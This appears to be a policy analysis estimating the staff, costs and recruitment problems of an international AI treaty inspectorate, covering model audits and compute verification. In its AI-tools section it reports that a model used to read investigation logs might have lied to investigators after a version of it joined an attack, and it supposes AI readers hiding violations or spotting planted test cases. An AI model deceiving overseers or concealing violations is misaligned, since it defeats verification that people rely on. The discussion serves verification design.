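The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers a starting list of developers: five American companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one French company (Mistral). Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain might also claim a role in auditing it. The index must rank at least one more company, because xAI came seventh and Mistral last. It also grades companies on safety, not ability, so some of them may be more than a year behind the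 best.

The number of releases per company in the table below is an assumption. One model a year would be right if a treaty counted only major new generations, but too low if it counted every significant model. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The middle case therefore assumes three models per company and the high case six. The low, middle and high cases assume 4, 12 and 36 person-years per audit, respectively.

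| Country | Companies named | Low: 1 model each, 4 person-years | Middle: 3 models each, 12 person-years | High: 6 models each, 36 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 20 | 180 | 1,080 |
| China | 1 | 4 | 36 | 216 |
| France | 1 | 4 | 36 | 216 |
| All | 7 | 28 | 252 | 1,512 |

The low and high cases combine extremes, so both are unlikely. A country with many releases would probably not give each one the most labor-intensive audit. If each American company had one full audit a year, at 12 person-years, and its two other models took a quarter of that effort each, the American total would fall from 180 person-years to 90. If a narrower definition of frontier models covered only three American companies, the middle case would fall to 108 person-years.

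In the middle case, computing power would cost much less than staff. If each of the 15 American audits used $400,000 of computing power, as the METR investigation did, the total would be $6 million a year. The 180 auditors would cost $63 million at $350,000 each.

The authority would also need more staff in its busiest months than the yearly average. If a company is waiting to release a model, the authority may have only two months for the audit, and an audit of 12 person-years would then need about 72 people. If 15 audits were spread evenly over the year, two or three would be under way at any time, and 180 people could just manage them. If four companies finished their models in the same month, the authority would need 288 people or would have to make some of the companies wait.

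The American and Chinese totals would also swap if states inspected each other, as the parties to most bilateral arms control agreements have done. In the middle case, China would need 180 person-years to audit the American models, while the United States would need 36 to audit DeepSeek's. Each additional Chinese developer would add 36 person-years to the American total.

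## How much work is it to verify frontier computing power?

Keeping one inspector on duty day and night at every large AI data centre in the world would take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 people. Even the low figure is about four times the 252 person-years in the middle case for auditing frontier models. Using cameras and regular visits instead could reduce the staff needed to between 180 and 1,800. Most of these figures are calculated from stated assumptions, and they depend heavily on how many sites a treaty covers.

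### How many large data centres there are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. An American company may keep its chips in several countries, so the owner's nationality isn't enough to locate them. Epoch matched only about 3 million chips, 15 per cent of the total, to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings.

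These data allow only a rough range for the number of sites, because they do not count sites by country. If every site held 100,000 chips, the world would have 202 sites, including 11 for the chips attributed to China. If every site held 10,000, it would have 2,020, including 112 for China's chips.

A separate 2023 estimate, also cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. About 10,000 H100 chips need that much power. The estimate includes data centres without AI chips, but it probably omits many in China and is now three years old. It falls within the range of 202 to 2,020, so 202 and 2,020 are the low and high cases below.

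### Declaring sites and counting chips

People do most of the work of declaring sites, but there is little work to do if a treaty covers only large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same register as the draft treaty described earlier. If an official needs one day to check one site's update, checking four updates a year for each site would take about 4 people for 202 sites and 38 for 2,020.

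The proposed register would cover many more clusters, because its threshold is only 16 H100s. In 2023 the world had an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If all of them had AI chips to declare, checking the updates would take 190 to 565 people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would avoid most of this work.

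Inspectors also count chips in person, comparing the serial numbers in the racks with those on the register. Scher and Thiergart propose that they look for a random sample of the declared chips, but even a full count would be manageable. If an inspector needs two minutes for a server with eight chips, a site with 100,000 chips would take about 420 hours, or 52 working days for one person. Counting all 20.2 million chips would take about 50 person-years, so meeting the 120-day deadline for the first register would require about 150 people.

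Maintaining the register also takes work between counts. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, inspectors may watch every transfer of chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

### Testing chips for tampering

An owner could keep a chip in the right rack and still deceive inspectors, for instance by altering it to hide what it has been computing. Finding such changes takes much longer than reading a serial number, so inspectors would have to test a random sample of chips.

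If a share *f* of the chips has been altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, inspectors must check 299 chips if 1 per cent are altered and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. With 1,700 working hours a year, that allows at most 1.7 hours per chip. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's activity log and looks for physical damage to the parts that protect the log from tampering. At 1.7 hours each, 299 checks take about 510 hours and 2,995 take about 5,100 hours, or three person-years.

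The formula slightly overstates the work at small sites, because inspectors would not test the same chip twice. At a site with 10,000 chips, 10 of them altered, about 2,590 checks are enough. The bigger problem is that even a small percentage can be a large number of chips. One per cent of the world's chips is 202,000, enough for two of the largest data centres in the estimate above. A treaty could instead aim to find any group of 10,000 altered chips. If inspectors treated the world's chips as a single stock, that would take about 6,050 checks, or six person-years, each time.

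Such tests would miss changes inside the chip. *TPAD* (2015) discusses hidden malicious circuits, which inspectors can find by stripping a chip layer by layer and examining it under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip. If 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 contained such a circuit, inspectors would have to destroy 8 per cent of the batch for a 99 per cent chance of finding one. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would cost $250 million.

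Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a whole inspectorate would need. In the proposed scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model the chip is training. Inspectors then compare the snapshots on a sample of chips with the training records the owner has declared. A forbidden training run needs many chips for a long time, so inspectors only have to find one of those chips. Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, with 90 per cent probability, would take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each.

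The table applies Shavit's method to 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100. Faster chips would raise the numbers in proportion.

| Size of the forbidden run (operations) | Chip checks a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 604,000 | 604 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 156,000 | 156 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 12,200 | 12 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 117 | less than 1 |

Larger training runs are easier to detect because they leave traces on more chips. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the method would require about 1,500 inspectors. It also depends on logging software that only works on chips with suitable security features, which many chips already sold in 2023 lacked.

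### Cameras, seals and guards

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends video surveillance. It also recommends inspecting at random times and on short notice, which makes it riskier to cheat between visits.

Surveillance equipment can handle most of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips and having both sides monitor the gates through which hardware enters and leaves. They think ordinary fences and security cameras would probably be good enough if the other side could use them too, and that such a system could be ready in less than two years. Tamper-evident seals would show whether someone had opened a server.

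People would still have to install the equipment, respond to alarms and check that nobody had tampered with it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, lists what needs constant monitoring, including everyone who enters a data centre, the devices they touch, the outside perimeter and the monitoring equipment's cables. Inspectors would check seals and sensors only occasionally, by random sample.

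The most labor-intensive option is to have a person keep watch. As calculated earlier, staffing one post around the clock takes a little over five people. The table shows the staff needed for one post at each site.

| Chips | Number of chips | Sites of 100,000 chips | Inspectors | Sites of 10,000 chips | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to China | 1.1 million | 11 | 57 | 112 | 580 |
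| All others | 19.1 million | 191 | 980 | 1,908 | 9,800 |
| World | 20.2 million | 202 | 1,040 | 2,020 | 10,400 |

One person per site may be too few. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Thirty people can fill almost six posts around the clock. With thirty inspectors per site, 202 data centres would need about 6,100 inspectors.

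A permanent post at each of 202 sites would take 1,040 people, or about five per post. Remote monitoring would take about 104 operators if one operator at a time can watch the cameras at ten sites. Visiting each site four times a year, with four inspectors for five days per visit, would take another 76 people, for a total of 180. Remote monitoring and visits at 2,020 sites would take 1,800 people.

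Visits also create work for host countries. At the British rate of 15 person-days of escorting per inspection, four visits a year to 202 sites would take 57 escorts worldwide. China would need about three for its 11 sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so this check has to rely mostly on monitoring equipment.

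Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, describe six ways to do it, each meant to be able to detect violations independently:

- security features built into the chips, which can record what the chips do
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors, which measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
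- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by states

The three that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The three that rely on equipment could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

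Verification needs equipment because there are too many computing jobs for people to check. *A system overview* predicts that a verification system will screen millions of jobs a day, even if it takes only a small sample. Checking a million jobs a day by hand, at one minute each, would take about 3,600 full-time staff. People would be better employed investigating alarms. If one job in 100,000 raised a false alarm and each alarm took a person a day to resolve, 17 people could handle the alarms from a million jobs a day.

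Those 17 would have the difficult job of working out why a record doesn't match the actual computation. The cause may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the treaty, but the inspectorate would be useless if it dismissed them all as faults.

Sampling can miss a small number of false records, just as it can miss a small number of altered chips. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that an auditor who opens each record with a probability of 10 per cent has a better than 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of fifty false records, but only a 10 per cent chance of opening a single false one. This is less serious for large training runs, which produce many records.

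A treaty could also require inspectors to approve training runs in advance. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If there were 1,000 such runs a year and each country's inspector spent two days on each, the approvals would take 19 people. But 16 H100s can complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week, so there could be many more than 1,000 runs a year.

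The cost of the equipment is uncertain. *A system overview* sets a target of less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, 1 per cent is about $31 million and 10 per cent about $310 million. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can meet these targets.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All these checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. Satellites and electricity records would narrow the search for other chips, and people would follow up on the leads.

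Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers that are rare on buildings of that size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

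Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A constant load of 10 megawatts attracts attention, but it could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines, and sending two inspectors to each for two days would take less than three person-years. At 0.1 megawatts, there are millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone. Inspecting 1 per cent of one million customers at the same rate would take about 190 people.

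These methods work less well against a government that is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding sites underwater, though it was unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train frontier models.

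Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced AI chips in 2024. Staffing one round-the-clock post at each of 20 plants would take 103 people, and putting a team the size of Votkinsk's at each would take 600. If no new chips could go missing, inspectors looking for hidden sites would only have to find chips made before the treaty. People who build or run a secret data centre could report it, though a small site would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

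### What existing inspectorates manage

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit. That works out to about four or five facilities and 11 activities a year per inspector, though the figures may not be from the same year.

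At that rate, 202 data centres would need 44 inspectors and 2,020 would need 435. Scher and colleagues count only "over 700" declared facilities under IAEA monitoring, perhaps because they define a facility differently. Using 700 as the number of IAEA-monitored facilities raises the estimates to 81 and 808 inspectors, respectively.

| Inspectorate | Staff | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| US team at Votkinsk | 30 | one missile factory |
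| OPCW | about 100 | chemical industry and weapons sites worldwide |
| IAEA | 280 inspectors | 700 to 1,300 or more nuclear facilities |
| AI inspectorate, remote monitoring | 180 to 1,800 | 202 to 2,020 data centres |
| AI inspectorate, one permanent post per site | 1,040 to 10,400 | 202 to 2,020 data centres |

Remote monitoring of 202 data centres would therefore take fewer people than the IAEA has, but more per site. The higher staffing per site would be justified because an owner can switch a data centre from a permitted task to a forbidden one much faster than a country can enrich uranium.

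The IAEA needs fewer inspectors because it uses cameras and seals between visits. In the arms control data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected one another. If the United States and China inspected each other mainly by camera, they would be departing from usual practice. They would also have to build the system much faster than the IAEA did. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement.

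The chemical weapons authorities show that hosting inspectors doesn't take a large team, but an AI authority would need many more people if it had to run the checks itself.

### Inspectors now or hardware later

Experts disagree about whether states could verify an AI agreement today. Supporters of "whole-lab inspection" think states could do it with human inspectors alone. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, question employees and enter the data centres. AI companies already keep detailed logs, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could use AI to search the logs and then examine anything suspicious themselves.

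Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would rely mainly on purpose-built hardware, which they expect to be ready in a few years. They consider checks by people quick to set up and politically useful, but too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own.

Their preferred system would record short digital fingerprints of all data in a monitored data centre without revealing the data. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Computers there would check whether the data match the fingerprints and whether the computation broke the rules. The inspecting state would learn only the result. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, but separate devices on the network might take only months to design, build and install.

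The disagreement is largely about secrecy. Supporters of whole-lab inspection accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that this would change little because China and the United States can already steal much of what AI companies know. Harack and colleagues want a system that could also cover computers used by armed forces and intelligence agencies, but no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors read the logs from those computers. Whole-lab inspection is therefore more plausible for commercial companies than for secret government projects, and a treaty that left out those projects would give governments an obvious place to cheat.

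The two methods also require different numbers of staff. If each AI company needed 30 inspectors, as many as the United States had at Votkinsk, the seven companies counted in the previous section would need 210. China would have to send 150 inspectors to the five American companies, while the United States would send 30 to DeepSeek. The total would not rise with the number of data centres as long as the companies' records were complete, but inspectors would still have to count chips and search for hidden sites to check that they were.

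Monitoring hardware would take more work at the start. If fitting and jointly checking a monitoring device took one hour per eight-chip server, equipping all 20.2 million chips would take almost 1,500 person-years, or about 500 people for three years. Many of them could be ordinary data centre technicians, but the other side would have to check their work. After that, the inspectorate could shrink towards the 180 people needed for remote monitoring of 202 sites. Some inspectors would still be needed, because someone with enough time alone with a monitoring device may find a way to fool it.

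In the low case, a treaty that started with inspectors and added hardware later would need about 1,040 people for permanent posts in its first years, plus the technicians who install the hardware. The inspectorate would therefore need its largest staff when it had the least experience.

### Training spread over small sites

A company could try to evade the checks by dividing one training run among many small data centres linked by fast connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will soon work almost as well as training in one place, so they want checks to cover small sites too.

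Permanent posts become impractical if the chips are spread across many sites. At 5,000 chips per site, the world would have 4,040 sites, and staffing one post at each around the clock would take 20,800 people. At 1,000 chips per site, it would take 104,000 people. Monitoring the 4,040 sites remotely would take about 3,600 people, on the same assumptions as before.

Random sampling is less affected by the number of sites. Finding a group of 10,000 altered chips takes about 6,050 checks wherever the chips are, but inspectors travel more when there are more sites. If each site visit takes two person-days of travel, checking chips at 202 sites takes about 8 person-years in total. With 4,040 sites, the same sample would include chips from about 3,100 of them, and the work would rise to 36 person-years.

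A treaty could also make small sites less useful for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still exchange enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would then check cables and network equipment, which is easier than judging what each chip is computing.

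Scher and colleagues would go further and require owners to move scattered chips into fewer, larger data centres. The owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving the chips from 4,040 sites into 202 would cut the staff needed for permanent posts from 20,800 to 1,040. But the larger data centres may not have enough space, and building more could take longer than the 120 days the proposal allows.

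## Can hiring, private auditors or AI tools close the gap?

A treaty authority could probably recruit people for most of its work, because only about a quarter of a model evaluation needs the researchers whom AI companies pay most. Private auditors and AI tools could reduce the number of public staff it needs. But public employees would still have to test models in depth and judge the evidence, and the experts who can do that are hard to keep.

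### What the jobs pay

The table compares advertised salaries at the national bodies with figures that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give without a source for treaty inspectors and engineers. The British figures use the same exchange rate as before.

| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, most technical offers | £65,000–145,000 ($86,000–193,000) |
| CAISI, research scientist | $120,579–195,200 |
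| EU AI Office, adverts in 2025 | $55,000–120,000 |
| IAEA and OPCW, inspectors | $80,000–130,000 |
| AI companies, senior machine-learning engineers on frontier models | $500,000–3 million |

The CAISI range comes from NIST's December 2025 vacancy notice, *Apply on USAJobs*. On these figures, a senior engineer at an AI company earns 2.6 to 16 times the top British salary. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly thought that the Office's lead scientific adviser could earn six or seven figures at a leading AI company.

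Matching the lower end of company pay would not cost a large state much. In the middle case for model audits, raising the pay of all 180 American auditors from $195,200 to $500,000 would add about $55 million a year. The larger obstacle is that civil service pay scales rarely allow such salaries.

Britain partly avoids this problem with its technical allowance, which makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 total at the top level. But that total has not kept up with ordinary civil service pay. An older advert, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered the same total with a base salary of £68,770. By August 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so the only gain was a larger pension contribution.

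A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) suggests that the British government build on the institute's example by classing more technology jobs across its departments as research spending, which would allow higher salaries. A report quoted by Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT says it is "unrealistic" for the government to match private salaries but still calls for a better offer for technical staff.

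### Recruitment and retention

The British institute's record suggests that low pay does not prevent recruitment if the work is attractive and hiring is quick. Its technical staff include people from leading AI companies. Candidates at AI companies often start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the Commission, which polices fair hiring in the British civil service, began letting the institute fill a small number of posts without open competition, provided it kept to agreed limits on the type of job and held several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later raised the number of posts and extended the method to other organisations.

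Both the Commission and the institute call the scheme a success, and both have an interest in saying so. The institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles in November 2026. This is an independent sign of success if the posts were full, but it could also mean that there was no money for more.

Another AI unit in the same department did much worse at hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds software for the civil service, had 46 employees in June 2025 instead of the promised 70, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). It spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year, which the department blamed mainly on recruitment delays. A treaty authority could therefore receive its full budget and still have too few auditors.

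Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, names other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, and hiring panels that score every candidate the same way can overlook people with rare skills. Security vetting can also keep experts from doing classified work if they have not lived in Britain for long.

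People who do join may not stay long. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job so far, but he left after about two years to return to California for family reasons and start a non-profit. This is only one case, but it shows that a body can lose a senior researcher for reasons that higher pay would not have changed. The hiring exceptions also cover only fixed periods, so some turnover results from the hiring terms themselves.

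In the United States, NIST advertised a CAISI research post under a rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The rule lets NIST skip the usual ranking of applicants, and the appointment can last up to four years. Besides its problem with pay, CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

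When auditors stay only a short time, an authority has to employ more of them. Suppose each new auditor trains for the first six months, and the authority always needs 180 fully trained auditors.

| Average stay | Staff needed | New recruits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 240 | 120 |
| 4 years | 206 | 51 |
| 7 years | 194 | 28 |

OPCW inspectors may stay for at most seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think even that limit causes a harmful loss of experience. Extending stays from two years to four would require 34 fewer posts and cut recruiting by more than half. A promotion scheme that kept people longer could therefore be worth more than a higher starting salary.

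### Which jobs need frontier researchers

Most treaty work does not require someone who could build a frontier model. The table below divides the 180 American auditors by the tasks in the estimate by Stein and colleagues. Each task's share of the auditors is nearly the same at the low and high ends of that estimate.

| Task | Suitable staff | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation, judging the evidence | frontier AI researchers | about 50 |
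| Expert red-teaming | biologists, chemists, hackers | about 40 |
| Human-interaction and systemic studies | psychologists, economists, other social scientists | about 80 |
| Benchmarks, documentation, project management | software engineers, managers | about 10 |

The division is rough, since some red-teaming also needs AI researchers, and someone has to design the tests. But it still reduces the number of people who are hardest to recruit from 180 to perhaps 50 or 70. The governance and data checks need staff beyond the 180, and accountants, lawyers and data specialists could do them. Security auditors from banks or power companies could check a developer's defences.

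Compute verification needs even fewer AI researchers. Data centre technicians can read serial numbers and install cameras, and clerks can maintain the register. The exceptions are the engineers who design the monitoring equipment and work out why a record doesn't match a computation.

Tom Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers in the world work on AI verification full time, and that fewer than three projects have more than five full-time staff. Milton runs a company that develops this technology and wants the government to fund the field, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. If he is even roughly right, higher salaries would at first only move these engineers between employers. States would have to train more, probably people who already work in data centre hardware and cybersecurity.

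### Private auditors

Most American experts in AI security work outside government, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). They work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. An authority could pay private firms for these experts' work instead of hiring the experts itself.

Stein and colleagues studied who does the audits in nine high-risk fields. In aviation, public officials play a large part in developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the information is sensitive, rules are costly to check, risks are uncertain and failures could harm many outsiders.

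Frontier AI has all of these features, but some parts of an audit have them more than others. Stein and colleagues would leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public supervision, along with "black-box" tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. Public bodies would take part directly in tests of dangerous abilities, above all "grey-box" and "white-box" tests, in which the auditor can see some or all of the model's inner workings. The nine cases show how governments usually divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether this division leads to better audits.

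Private firms could do the governance, data and cybersecurity checks for the 15 American audits, which would take 9 to 34 person-years in the middle case. If the firms also ran the human-interaction and systemic studies, which mostly require only ordinary access to a model, the authority would need about 100 auditors instead of 180, but those would still include all 50 of the scarce frontier researchers. An authority that outsourced the difficult tests as well might lose the ability to tell a good audit from a bad one. This is one reason Stein and colleagues advise safety institutes to do some audits themselves.

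California may soon have an official list of AI auditing firms. SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would require a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. According to TNW, the legislature had passed the bill by 5 September 2026, but it was not yet law. Illinois's SB 315 could also be a source of auditors, but its start date and payment rules are unconfirmed. Certification would help a treaty authority find qualified firms but would not by itself create more experts.

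Payment is the main weakness of private auditing. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor risks losing a customer by reporting bad news. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait for a set period before moving between a company and an audit role. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The waiting periods would make audits more credible but exclude some of the best-qualified people, who have often just left an AI company.

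Even with good safeguards, private audits may not satisfy a treaty partner. China would have little reason to accept an American firm's finding that an American company had obeyed the treaty, whoever paid for the audit. Private auditors can therefore help more with a national authority's domestic checks than with checks between rival states.

### Industry fees

A government can remove part of the conflict of interest by collecting money from all AI companies and choosing the auditors itself. The companies would still pay, but none could dismiss its auditor. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both safety institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees.

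Many regulators already charge the companies they oversee. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its funding from the firms it supervises, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. American makers of medical devices pay part of the cost of reviewing their products. The European Commission charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income for supervising them. A fee on net income would suit AI badly, because a company that made a loss would pay nothing however many models it released.

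A levy on revenue would be more reliable. Stein and colleagues assumed that the American AI industry had yearly revenue of $25 billion. A levy of 0.25 per cent on that revenue would raise about $63 million, enough to pay for the 180 auditors. If revenue were $100 billion, a levy of about 0.06 per cent would pay for them.

A government could instead fund compute verification by charging owners for each chip. The 180 people needed to monitor 202 sites remotely would cost another $63 million a year, or about $3 per chip across 20.2 million chips. Permanent posts at the same sites would cost about $18 per chip. Monitoring hardware would cost far more than the staff, even if it added only 1 per cent to the price of an H100, or about $310 per chip.

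Fees do not reduce the workload. They provide steadier money than yearly appropriations, but an authority bound by the ordinary pay scale still could not offer $500,000 salaries. Fees can also make an authority depend on a few payers. If five companies each paid a fifth of $63 million, the closure of one would leave a gap of $12.6 million, the cost of 36 auditors.

### AI tools

AI tools save the most work where auditors must read large numbers of logs. A model reads each log, answers a fixed set of questions about it and marks suspicious passages. People then read only the marked passages. In the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI, reading every transcript by hand would have taken 76 person-years and cost about $27 million, compared with $400,000 in credits for the AI readers.

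Similar tools could reduce the work of compute verification. If image recognition let one operator watch 20 sites instead of 10, remote monitoring of 202 sites would take about 128 people instead of 180. The original estimate also includes 76 people who visit the sites, and software would not replace them.

An unreliable AI reader can still be useful if its mistakes are independent. Suppose it misses half of all suspicious passages and a violation leaves ten such passages. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if the AI reader is hiding the violation, its mistakes are not independent, and it may miss all ten every time.

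In the investigation at OpenAI, investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, according to TNW. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

A company under inspection could also alter its model so that it missed certain evidence. If the model ran on the company's own computers, the company might see the inspectors' questions and learn what they suspected. A treaty authority would do better to run a freely downloadable model on its own computers and compare that model's answers with those of models from other developers. It could also plant known violations in the logs to measure how many the model finds, although a capable model might recognise them as planted.

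People can check the AI reader by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a tenth of the transcripts contain evidence of a violation, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At 100 hours per transcript, reading the sample takes about 1.7 person-years. That is far less than 76 person-years, but far more than the three investigators spent at OpenAI.

Some information is too sensitive for auditors to see, which makes their work harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise it for them. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditors could not compare the summary with the original, so both sides would have to trust the model that wrote it.

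### Pooled staff

States can also avoid duplicating work by sharing an inspectorate. If ten states each audited all 21 frontier models in the middle case separately, they would need 2,520 auditors in total. A common inspectorate would need 252, or about 25 from each state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favour a common body for a treaty with many members because governments would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

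National institutes already share some of their work. In May 2026 the British institute agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany, according to AISI. It also published parts of the software behind its evaluations, which saves other institutes from building their own. Sharing the test questions is riskier, because a company that obtained them could train its model to pass.

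States could staff a common inspectorate by lending it experts for a few years. They would bring current knowledge and then take their experience home. But an inspector who expects to return to a ministry, or to a company that the inspectorate audits, may hesitate to embarrass it. The EU limits national influence on its scientific panel by appointing no more than three of the 60 members from any one country, according to TNW. A similar rule for inspectors would make the staff more balanced but would exclude some qualified Americans and Chinese, since most frontier developers are in those countries.

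Secrecy also limits pooling. An inspector who learns how to draw dangerous biological advice out of a model could take that knowledge home. British security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, or ten for the highest level, so most foreign secondees could not do the most sensitive work there. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects secrets better, but the rest of the team has to rely on what their colleagues report.

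Pooling would help least in a treaty between the United States and China alone, because each would want its own people to check the other. Even with pooling, each state would have to keep its own register and escort visitors. The two could, however, develop methods together. Milton recommends joint experiments in which governments and companies try to defeat each other's verification tools, like the nuclear verification experiment that the United States and the Soviet Union ran together. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A similar trial at one data centre would take few staff and show how many inspectors such a site needs.

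## Which states could staff a treaty authority?

Among the states and blocs that would have frontier developers to audit, only the United Kingdom clearly has enough technical staff for a MIDDLE treaty, and treaty work would occupy about two-fifths of that staff. The United States would need 5 to 14 times the technical staff that CAISI probably has, and the EU would need one to two times the technical staff in its safety unit. The size of China's staff is unknown. Most other states would need only a handful of people.

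### Where the work falls

An authority's workload depends mainly on how many developers and data centres are on its territory. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing power at about 75 per cent in 2025 and the EU's at less than 5 per cent. All the publicly known major AI data centres in Europe combined seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known large sites.

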